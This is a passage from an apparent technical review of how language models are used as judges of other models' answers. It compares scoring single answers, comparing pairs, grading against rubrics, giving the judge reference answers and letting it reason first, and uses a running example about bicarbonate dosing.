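The best reply to the objection is that much of the loss comes from using only the most likely score. Licht and colleagues tested this on three sets of political texts, using rankings from human comparisons as the standard. The most likely scores bunched badly, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign ads either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. When the researchers instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probability, and included five scored examples in the prompt, pointwise scoring ordered the texts as well as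 pairwise comparison or better. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the rank correlation with the human standard on the ads was 0.92 for pointwise scoring and 0.87 for pairwise comparison. The corresponding figures were 0.87 and 0.84 for fear of immigration, and 0.66 and 0.56 for grandstanding in Congress.

However, its pointwise scores were less accurate about the distances between texts on two of the three sets. The mean also can't separate answers when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one digit. Llama-3.3-70B did this, so its scores stayed bunched even after averaging.

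Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied the same idea to AI agents' attempts at computer tasks on the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Ordinary single scores tied in 27% of comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy at giving the successful attempt the higher score rose from 73.1% using one score token to 77.5% using the probabilities of 20. Averaging 16 repeated evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. The judge scored both attempts in one prompt, so the result supports using the mean but not scoring each answer on its own.

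### Scales that shift

Scores depend on the numbers on the scale as well as on the judge and the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Of these scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on a scale of 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Changing the scale affected scores more on open-ended tasks and tasks with many instructions than on tasks with checkable answers.

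The largest changes came from scales that few people would choose. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 on the scale of 0 to 5, 93.3 on 0 to 100 and 89.9 on 0.74 to 1.48. Some of the movement may be noise. One analysis found that 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points on that last scale, while another found 13.8%. Scores were generally steadier with stronger judges and usually steadier with wider ranges.

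A shift in a judge's scores does little harm if the answers stay in the same order. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, changing the prompt moved the scores of two OpenAI judges but left the rankings nearly the same, with correlations above 0.9. Each score was an average of 64 calls, so scores from single calls would probably be less stable.

For uses that need a pass mark, Sunkavalli recommends correcting the judge against 30 to 100 human-scored essays, which removed most of the error that this kind of correction can remove. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each model update detected four of five shifts. Averaging repeated calls doesn't replace the correction, because it doesn't remove a judge's tendency to score harshly. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) suggests a cheaper method, which is to put one scored answer in the prompt for comparison.

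### Describing what each score means

A scale rubric is meant to fix in advance what each score means. For the bicarbonate question, a 5 could mean a safe dose with a reason for correcting only partly, a 3 a safe dose without a reason, and a 1 a dose that might harm the patient. Answer A should then get a 5 and Answer B a 1, however confident B sounds. The judge no longer has to decide whether correct arithmetic makes up for a dangerous recommendation.

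Prometheus, an early open judge built on Llama 2, learned to score answers individually from 100,000 examples with rubrics, reference answers and feedback written by GPT-4. Its successor, Prometheus 2, added pairwise comparison by merging the weights of two copies of a model, one trained to score and the other to compare. The Prometheus 2 paper reports that merging worked better than training one model on both tasks.

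The evidence that describing the levels of a scale improves scores is mixed. Licht and colleagues found that anchoring the points of the scale was not consistently better than providing five randomly chosen examples. Wang and colleagues found that Prometheus-2-7B was less accurate than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench and about equal on MT-Bench. But in their pointwise prompt they asked only for a number from 1 to 9 and didn't describe the levels, so they didn't test Prometheus's learned skill of scoring against descriptions.

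### Training a pointwise judge on pairs

Training on comparisons can also improve a judge that will later score one answer at a time. Ordinary pointwise training data contains answers to different questions, which vary in topic, length and tone as well as quality. A judge trained on Answer B and a good answer about asthma might learn that long answers are bad. If it were instead trained on B and a copy that changed only the final advice from 780 to 150 mEq, only the dose could explain the different labels.

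Zangooei and colleagues built such pairs with a method they call Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation. For each labeled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two in both orders, and they kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the intended labels. They trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six yes-or-no criteria, such as factual correctness and the absence of criminal content, using the original answers and the pairs together. They tested these versions only on single answers.

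They measured macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives both labels equal weight. The averages over the six criteria were:

| Judge | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without extra training | 74.5 |
| Trained on pairs only | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash without extra training | 78.6 |
| Scoring and comparing models merged, as in Prometheus 2 | 86.6 |
| Trained on single answers only | 87.9 |
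| Trained on single answers and pairs | 90.4 |

Adding the pairs helped on all six criteria. The gain was largest for detecting made-up content, from 94.9 to 99.6, and smallest for unsafe content, where it was about as large as the variation between runs. The advantage over Gemini is less surprising, because the small judges had learned each dataset's labeling standard.

The combined training set was about twice as large as the single-answer set, and the study has no control with the same amount of extra single-answer data. Each version was trained only once. Some pairs were also less closely matched than the method intends. In the published example, a user asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives instructions that read like the rules of a video game, and its counterpart is a formal refusal. The two differ in tone and content as well as safety, so a judge could learn to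 reward the wording of refusals.

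## The case for grading against a list of criteria

Expected scores of 7.7 for Answer A and 7.5 for Answer B don't show that B's dose could hurt the patient. Malaquias (2026), in *Prosa*, objects to overall scores partly for this reason. When a judge has to combine many qualities into one number, the number doesn't show the judge's reasons, is hard to reproduce, and is reliable only if the judge is strong.

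A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. Deciding whether an answer is good medical advice requires a judge to know medicine and weigh safety against clarity, whereas checking whether it recommends about 150 mEq over four hours only requires careful reading. Gunjal and colleagues therefore want every criterion to contain all the information needed to check it. An expert can then do the difficult thinking once, when writing the criteria, and a cheap model can apply them to thousands of answers.

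People can also check each verdict separately. If a judge wrongly marks the dose criterion as met for Answer B, a doctor can spot the mistake and correct that verdict without regrading the rest.

Grading against a list of criteria depends on experts being able to say in advance what matters. They usually can for a drug dose, but Yang and colleagues' study of legal tasks suggests that this is harder in other fields.

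### Kinds of rubric

Rubrics differ in the form of the verdict (yes or no, or a level on a scale) and in whether every prompt gets the same criteria. These choices are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Checklist | Scale rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every prompt | "Is the answer concise?" | Grammar, from 1 to 5, with a description of each level |
| Written for one prompt | "Does it recommend about 150 mEq over four hours?" | Five descriptions of better and worse answers to the bicarbonate question |

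*RubriX* (2026) tests judges on several types of rubric. ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, uses the same five-level scales for every essay, while BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, has a separate five-level rubric for each task. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, uses criteria that an answer either meets or fails.

A scale can record that an explanation is partly clear, which a yes-or-no criterion can't. But LLM judges and people may understand the levels differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three current low-cost models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On yes-or-no criteria for medical and chemistry answers, the models agreed with the human verdict 70–80% of the time. On learner essays, they gave the same level as people only 14–30% of the time, while one human rater matched the average of the other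 raters 51% of the time.

Guessing one of five levels is harder than guessing yes or no, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. The essays were also an extreme case among the seven sets with scales. But the models clearly erred toward low ratings. People gave 36% of their essay ratings at level 4 or 5, and none of the three models gave more than about 4% at those levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written descriptions left out. A criterion that names a dose leaves less room for such conventions.

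Generic criteria take less work to write because one list serves every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried a list of four criteria: the answer has no factual errors, covers the essential parts of the question, is concise and meets the user's practical needs. On the bicarbonate question, a judge with this list still has to work out whether 780 mEq is safe. A prompt-specific rubric supplies that information, but someone has to write a new one for every prompt.

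### Combining the verdicts

With explicit combination, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. RaR-Medicine labels each criterion as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and Gunjal and colleagues give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A Pitfall criterion covers a common mistake and is phrased positively, so an answer earns the credit by avoiding the mistake.

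This is the dataset's rubric for the bicarbonate question, in shortened form, applied to the two answers:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full dose | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to correct only in part at first | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
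| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit is severe | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Answer A scores 2.9 / 5.3 = 0.55 and Answer B scores 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45. A, the safer answer, wins only narrowly, even though B recommends more than five times the right dose. In the dataset, each criterion is also worth between −1 and 5 points, and by that count A leads by just 11 to 10.

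The cause is partial credit. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics define an Essential criterion as one that an answer must meet to be valid, but the weighted sum doesn't enforce this, so B can make up for a dangerous dose with correct arithmetic. Keeping only the two Essential criteria makes things worse, because A meets the one about the dose and B meets the one about the formula, so they tie at 0.5.

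B could even overtake A. If it added a sentence about the risk of correcting too fast but still recommended 780 mEq, it would earn another 0.9 and score 0.62.

One remedy is to give the decisive criterion far more weight. If the safe dose had a weight of 5 instead of 1, A would score 0.74 and B 0.26. Another is a gate, where an answer that fails the dose criterion scores zero whatever else it contains. Because a single wrong verdict can then give a good answer a zero, gates suit criteria that a judge can check reliably.

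The wording of a criterion can affect the score too. In the full rubric, the criterion about the steps also requires the answer to give an adjusted dose, which B never does. A strict judge would fail B on that criterion, lowering its score to 0.32. Splitting the criterion in two would remove the ambiguity.

With implicit combination, the judge reads all the criteria and their labels and gives the answer one score, from 1 to 10 in Gunjal and colleagues' version. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat the dangerous dose as decisive. In their training experiments, this worked better overall than the weighted sum. But the score no longer shows which criteria the judge relied on. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons, where a single verdict on the whole rubric doesn't show which criterion decided it.

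A judge may also weigh the criteria badly. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave judges rubrics written by people and examined the mistakes the judges still made. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for some code. The judge noted that one answer was incomplete but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers failed a required criterion, and the judge picked the one that met four of the five criteria.

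### One call per criterion or one call for all

Explicit combination needs a verdict on each criterion, but the judge can give all the verdicts in one call. The argument for separate calls comes from research on the halo effect in human raters, where a good impression of one quality tends to raise a person's ratings of unrelated qualities. Similarly, a judge that has just approved B's arithmetic might grade B's dose more generously.

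*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared using one call per criterion with using one call for the whole list when judging whether answers had followed instructions. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the answer met and on criteria that it failed, so guessing scores 50%. When the judges explained their verdicts, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with a single call, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 77.4% and 69.9%. The gaps were about the same without explanations.

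The benchmark's design probably exaggerates the advantage of grading criteria one at a time. Four judges first graded each whole list in one call, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then graded the disputed criteria one at a time, and where they now agreed, their verdict became the correct label. The benchmark therefore leaves out most of the cases that whole-list grading handles well, and many of its labels come from one-at-a-time grading.

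Separate calls also made judges more consistent with one another. On another benchmark, three judges graded the same model's answers. With one call for the whole list and no explanations, the share of criteria marked as met ranged from 55% to 80%, depending on the judge. With separate calls and explanations, it ranged from 62% to 74%.

Separate calls raise the cost by less than they raise the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three judges both ways, and separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls. They mainly studied whether cheaper classifiers could replace LLM judges, and they reached the same answer with either method. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the choice matters less for current models than Pan and colleagues' figures imply.

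Even a single narrow question can be hard for a judge. On the criteria on which the four judges still disagreed after separate calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that decided the labels for these cases. Some of the difficulty is avoidable, because a program could often check the order of items, which GPT-4o judged correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 79% for tone.

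Judges also disagree more about minor criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges on 2,793 verdicts about research reports. The judges' agreement (kappa) was 0.48 on nice-to-have criteria and 0.53–0.57 on more important ones. This extra noise is another reason to give minor criteria low weights.

### Where rubrics come from

The most direct way to get criteria is to ask experts to write them. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation. Few projects can afford this much expert work. Each conversation has its own criteria, weighted by clinical importance. Some criteria subtract points for harmful or unhelpful content, so an answer can score below zero. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each score is the points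 earned divided by the points available, and that the scores are averaged over conversations, with the final average kept between 0 and 100%.

A cheaper method is to have a model turn a reference answer into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science to produce rubrics for about 20,000 questions in each field, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The reference answer replaces the expert, so if it is wrong, the rubric will be wrong too, and a judge that follows the rubric will mark down correct answers. For example, the criterion about 150 mEq is correct only if the dataset's answer is.

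Researchers can also train a model to write rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) started from pairs in which one answer was preferred, and had a model list criteria that explain the preference. In one example, the task is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The model produced a hard rule, that the sentence must be negative, and two principles, that it should keep the original meaning and structure. The rejected answer fails the principle about meaning.

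The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge using it chose the preferred answer. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. The pair averaged 70.1% accuracy over ten tests, compared with 57.7% when the untrained model did both jobs. Because they trained both the writer and the judge, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better rubrics.

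Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternates between training a judge and training a rubric writer, keeping the other model fixed each time. The judge receives a reward for each verdict that matches the recorded preference, and the writer receives one when its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict. The judge is trained first because the writer's early rubrics vary a lot and would make training unstable. Average accuracy rose to 74.8%.

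Neither method checks whether a criterion is a good reason to prefer an answer. If people in the training data preferred confident answers, a criterion that rewards confidence would help the judge match their choices, so training would keep it.

### How rubrics affect a judge's accuracy

Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of different sizes on about 3,000 pairs of answers. Each pair contained a physician-approved answer and a copy that o3 had made worse, for example by removing a safety warning. The judges scored each answer alone, with or without a rubric. Rubrics improved every judge, and small judges gained the most, which fits the idea that a rubric supplies knowledge the judge lacks.

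The test favored rubrics, though. A model wrote the best-performing rubrics from reference answers, and those rubrics may have listed the details that o3 removed. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less but still beat overall scores.

Zhang and colleagues separated the judge's ability to write criteria from its ability to apply them. They collected 1,147 pairs, many of which had a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with one written by a model and with the human one. These are the accuracies in percent:

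| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

GPT-4o-mini judging with human-written rubrics easily beat Gemini 3 Pro judging without them. The pairs were chosen because they tend to mislead judges, so the gains on ordinary pairs are probably smaller. But this selection doesn't explain why human-written rubrics beat model-written ones by 22–28 points on the same pairs.

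The model-written rubrics often missed the point of the question. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they wrote didn't match any human criterion. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Using more human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 75.4% with two to 85.3% with eight.

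Shen and colleagues found that a poor rubric can be worse than none. They had GPT-4o write criteria from the prompt alone and apply them to 350 pairs from JudgeBench. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%, and Llama-3.1-405B fell from 57.4% to 41.5%. Both models also lost at least 10 points of accuracy on a large set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. Shen and colleagues attribute the losses to criteria that are too broad, overlap or reward the wrong thing. Ties may explain why accuracy on JudgeBench fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Under their rule, an answer wins only if it earns more credit than the other, and two answers that meet the same broad criteria tie.

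Recursive Rubric Decomposition shows the rubric writer eight sample answers. If more than two meet a criterion, the writer splits it into narrower ones. "Recommends a cautious dose" might become "recommends about 150 mEq" and "spreads the dose over four hours". The method discards a criterion that favors a weak model's answers over a strong model's, or that largely repeats another. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals. The average rubric grows from 7 criteria to about 20.

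The last step sets the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count twice. In the bicarbonate rubric, B earns 1.7 for its calculation, once for the formula and again for the steps. Shen and colleagues show that an upper limit on the chance of choosing the wrong answer falls as this ratio rises:

(w · μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here w is the list of weights, μ is how strongly each criterion favors the better answer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, which measures how much they vary together. Adding a useful criterion raises the numerator, while adding one that repeats another's errors raises the denominator. Estimating μ takes human labels, so the method uses only Σ and sets w = Σ^(−1/2) · 1, where 1 is a list of ones. If three criteria vary equally, two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent, the weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The correlated pair therefore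 counts for about 1.5 criteria instead of 2.

With this method, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and Llama 64.8%. The new weights account for only a small part of GPT-4o's gain, since equal weights gave 70.0%. The source of the sample answers mattered more. Half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accuracy was 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote them all. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so Gemini's samples may have contained solutions that GPT-4o couldn't find.

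The method may also work less well elsewhere. When *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reproduced it on Zhang and colleagues' pairs, accuracy was 57.6%, about the same as with simpler model-written rubrics. Building the rubrics also took a lot of grading, with about 273,000 verdicts on sample answers, or 238 per pair.

Whether a model-written rubric helps also depends on the task. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini wrote rubrics for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to apply. The rubrics raised accuracy from 13.2% to 42.5% on a test of precise instructions but lowered it from 89.6% to 79.6% on ordinary chat, compared with judging without a rubric. Precise instructions already contain most of the criteria, while in ordinary chat the rubric writer has to guess what matters.

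Clearer wording doesn't solve this problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a 2026 study of rubric clarification, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote rubrics without seeing any human labels. Five judges using the rewritten rubrics agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people didn't increase.

A good rubric also needs a judge that can find the relevant evidence. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could detect faults in the work of AI research agents. Rubrics helped every judge when it assessed the agents' final outputs, with the largest gain, 33.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results were mixed when judges assessed the whole research process, because they had to search long records for evidence and tell similar kinds of error apart.

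## The case for giving the judge a reference answer

A rubric breaks a good answer into separate requirements. If a good answer already exists, a developer can also show it to the judge.

A reference answer can help a judge because grading an answer often takes the same knowledge as writing one. A judge without knowledge of safe bicarbonate doses can assess Answer B only by its arithmetic and tone, which both make it look good. If the prompt includes the dataset's reference answer, the judge only has to compare B's recommended dose of 780 mEq with the reference's 150 mEq. A reference also takes less preparation than a rubric, because nobody has to choose criteria or weights.

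Paying for a stronger judge doesn't fully make up for missing information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges on claims that had to agree with a source document. The two more expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The best judge without the document reached a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, while the worst judge with it reached 77.5%. A source document differs from a reference answer, but both give the judge information it would otherwise lack.

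### How a judge uses a reference

In pointwise judging, the prompt contains the question, the reference and one candidate answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a prompt in which the judge must accept the candidate only if its final answer means the same as the reference. The judge must also ignore the candidate's reasoning, use no outside knowledge, and end with "True" or "False". Answer A passes and Answer B fails. B gets no credit for its correct arithmetic, which brought its score close to A's under the weighted rubric.

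In pairwise judging, the judge sees the reference alongside both candidates. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a prompt that describes the reference as effective and factually correct. They instruct the judge to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference, to consider how closely each candidate matches it, and to discourage content that goes beyond it. The judge must still choose the answer that better follows the user's instruction, and they run each comparison with the candidates in both orders.

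Either an expert or the judge can write the reference answer. An expert's reference can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. If the judge writes the reference before it sees the candidates, the reference adds no new knowledge, but mistakes in the candidates can't influence it.

### An early test on mathematics

Zheng and colleagues used references of the second kind in 2023. They had noticed that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to elementary math problems that it could solve when asked separately. They had it judge two weak models' answers to 10 math questions in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

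With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 judgments. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6. It often made exactly the same mistake as the candidates, whose answers were already in the prompt. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and then saw its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3. Twenty judgments are too few to show that a separate reference beats solving the problem in the same prompt, but the drop from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

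### Questions the judge can't answer

A self-written reference is useful only if the judge gets the answer right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) therefore checked whether each judge could answer the questions it was grading. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, for example on how a two-year telephone lease affects a year's accounts. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each answer three times, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

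Five of the six models then acted as judges, with no reference, with one they had written themselves, or with the human one. In the pairwise test, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. These are the judges' agreement scores with the experts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Own | Human |
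|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, every judge agreed much less with the experts on questions it had got wrong. Using the judge's own answer as the reference didn't help on those questions and usually lowered agreement, probably because it presented the judge's mistake as the standard. It did help on questions the judge could answer, which fits the result on GPT-4 and mathematics. Pointwise grading showed a similar pattern. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.16 without a reference, 0.13 with its own and 0.81 with the human one.

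A good reference can also make up for a weak judge. Krumdick and colleagues report that a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B with human references can judge the same answers better than GPT-4o without them. With human references, even the weakest judge beat every reward model in the study.

The human references also reduced self-preference. Judges wrongly passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or had written the reference themselves.

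The design favors the human references, because the experts saw them while marking the answers and a judge given the same references was partly copying the experts' standard. But the researchers also tested GPT-4o's own answers as references, on questions where the experts had marked those answers correct. Average kappa across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's correct answers and 0.69 with the human references. Correct content therefore seems to explain most of the gain.

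These judges are all from 2024 or early 2025, but in newer work, Kumar and colleagues also found that a reference helped on questions with a single right answer.

### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also edited human references to contain a mistake that changed the final answer. Average kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when judges had no reference and 0.50 when the reference came from an unrelated question. A plausible mistake does more harm than irrelevant text because judges mark correct answers wrong when those answers don't match the reference.

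Mistakes in reference answers are not rare. GPT-4 wrote the references that came with MT-Bench, and for 15 of the 40 math and reasoning questions, either the answer was wrong or the reasoning was invalid.

The kappas give a rough idea of how many errors a set of references can contain before it stops being useful. If a share q of the references is wrong, average agreement is about 0.61 × (1 − q) + 0.21 × q. This falls to 0.46 when q is about 37%, almost exactly the share of faulty references in the MT-Bench sample. The calculation is crude, because kappas don't average exactly and not every faulty reference had a wrong final answer, but it shows that errors in unchecked references can cancel the benefit of using them.

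A judge might catch some of these errors by trusting its own knowledge over the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often judges do this. They took factual questions from four datasets, replaced the correct reference with a wrong name or term, and asked thirteen judges to grade answers against it. A judge that followed the instruction would pass an answer that matched the wrong reference and fail the correct answer.

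GPT-4o often did not follow the reference. Its accuracy under this rule fell most, by 48.7 points, on science questions with an arbitrary wrong reference. A more forceful instruction reduced that drop to 34.1 points, while asking for written reasoning increased it to 66.2. When the wrong reference was plausible, written reasoning reduced the drop instead. GPT-5 almost always followed the reference, and its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points.

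Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrules the reference. That is right when the reference contains news from after the judge's training, such as the winner of a recent race, but overruling is useful when the reference is wrong. If the bicarbonate reference mistakenly recommended 780 mEq, a judge that follows references as closely as GPT-5 does would probably pass Answer B and fail Answer A, while GPT-4o might overrule it. The more closely a judge follows references, the more important it is for a person to check them. The prompt could also ask the judge to flag references that seem wrong.

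### Questions with many good answers

A judge may also reward resemblance to the reference instead of quality when the reference is right but isn't the only right answer. Suppose an invented Answer D to the bicarbonate question says, "Give 50 mEq and repeat the blood test. Give another 50 mEq only if the blood is still dangerously acidic, up to three doses in four hours." The total can't exceed 150 mEq, so the dose is safe by the dataset's standard.

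Whether D loses marks depends on the prompt. Reasoning doesn't count under the pointwise prompt, so an answer that reached 150 mEq by a different calculation would pass. D reaches a different final answer, a plan for between 50 and 150 mEq, and a strict judge could mark it "False". Under the pairwise prompt, D should beat B because its dose is much closer to the reference. D would probably lose to A, partly because its repeated blood tests go beyond the reference, although a doctor might well prefer D.

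On average, resemblance to a strong answer is a useful guide to quality. Shi and colleagues tested eleven open models as judges on five sets of human-labeled pairs that covered chat, summaries and instruction-following. GPT-4o wrote the references for most of the sets. The judges' average accuracy was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one. When they had only to pick the answer more similar to the reference, it was 77.7%.

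The weakest judge, Mistral-7B, improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. The instructions also mattered, since average accuracy was only 74.0% with an older prompt that showed GPT-4o's reference but said little about how to use it.

An average can hide the harm a reference does to the scoring of good but unusual answers. Kumar and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked judges to find errors in summaries of news articles. When judges were given the article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Judges given only the reference did no better than judges given neither text (balanced accuracy was 55.2% with the reference and 56.5% with neither). A summary can leave out a fact that the reference includes and still be accurate, but a judge that compares the two may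 report the omission as an error.

Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that references raised judges' accuracy on summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Shi and colleagues' judges chose between two summaries, and if both differ from the reference, the penalties partly cancel. When a judge lists the errors in a single summary, there is no second penalty to offset the first. References are therefore riskier for pointwise judging of open questions than for pairwise comparison.

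Turning a reference answer into criteria can preserve its knowledge without rewarding resemblance to it. Gunjal and colleagues did this for RaR-Medicine, and in *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) a model writes the reference answer and the weighted criteria together from a source document. A and D meet a criterion such as "recommends no more than about 150 mEq over the first four hours", while B fails it. But the criterion in the dataset specifies about 150 mEq, so a strict judge could still fail D. The conversion helps only if the criterion states what makes the reference good instead of repeating its wording.

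An experiment by Kumar and colleagues offers some support for giving the judge a reference answer. It varied four kinds of information, and telling the judge what an answer was required to do reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer.

### When a reference is worth its cost

Each of the financial questions and its reference took about an hour to write, clean and verify. That much work is reasonable for a benchmark, where the same reference can be used to grade every future model, but not for user requests that each appear once. References written by models are far cheaper. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 of them from DeepSeek-V3, less than a tenth of a cent each. For questions with one right answer, having a model write the reference and an expert check it is a sensible compromise, since verified GPT-4o answers gave most of the benefit of human ones.

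The judge also has to be capable enough to use the reference. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave three small Qwen 3 models references written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 85.7% for the model with 4 billion parameters and from 65.8% to 74.4% for the one with 1.7 billion. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, scored close to chance, at 51.5% without the reference and 50.1% with it.

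A reference helps less when the judge can work out the answer itself. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 96.1% on the same questions with no reference but with its built-in reasoning switched on. Expert references help most when the judge would get the answer wrong even after reasoning, as GPT-4o did on about a third of the financial questions.

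## The case for letting the judge reason before it decides

A judge that works through a problem before deciding may find errors it would otherwise miss. To grade Answer B properly, it has to check that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780, recognize that the question covers only the first four hours, take into account that rapid correction is risky, and decide that this risk outweighs the neat working. A judge that writes its reasoning first can take these steps one at a time and build on each result, whereas one that must answer with a single word has to do them all in the computation that produces that word.

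On this view, judging is a reasoning task, so the kind of training that made models better at mathematics should also make them better judges. A reasoning judge can also produce some of what rubrics and reference answers supply. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to reason and found that the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck their conclusions.

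Jayarao and colleagues tested the value of reasoning by switching it on and off in three small Qwen 3 models. They used RewardBench and showed each pair of answers in both orders. They also tried other ways of helping the judge with its reasoning off. These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the benchmark's four categories:

| Help given to the judge | Accuracy (%) | Compute compared with no help |
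|---|---|---|
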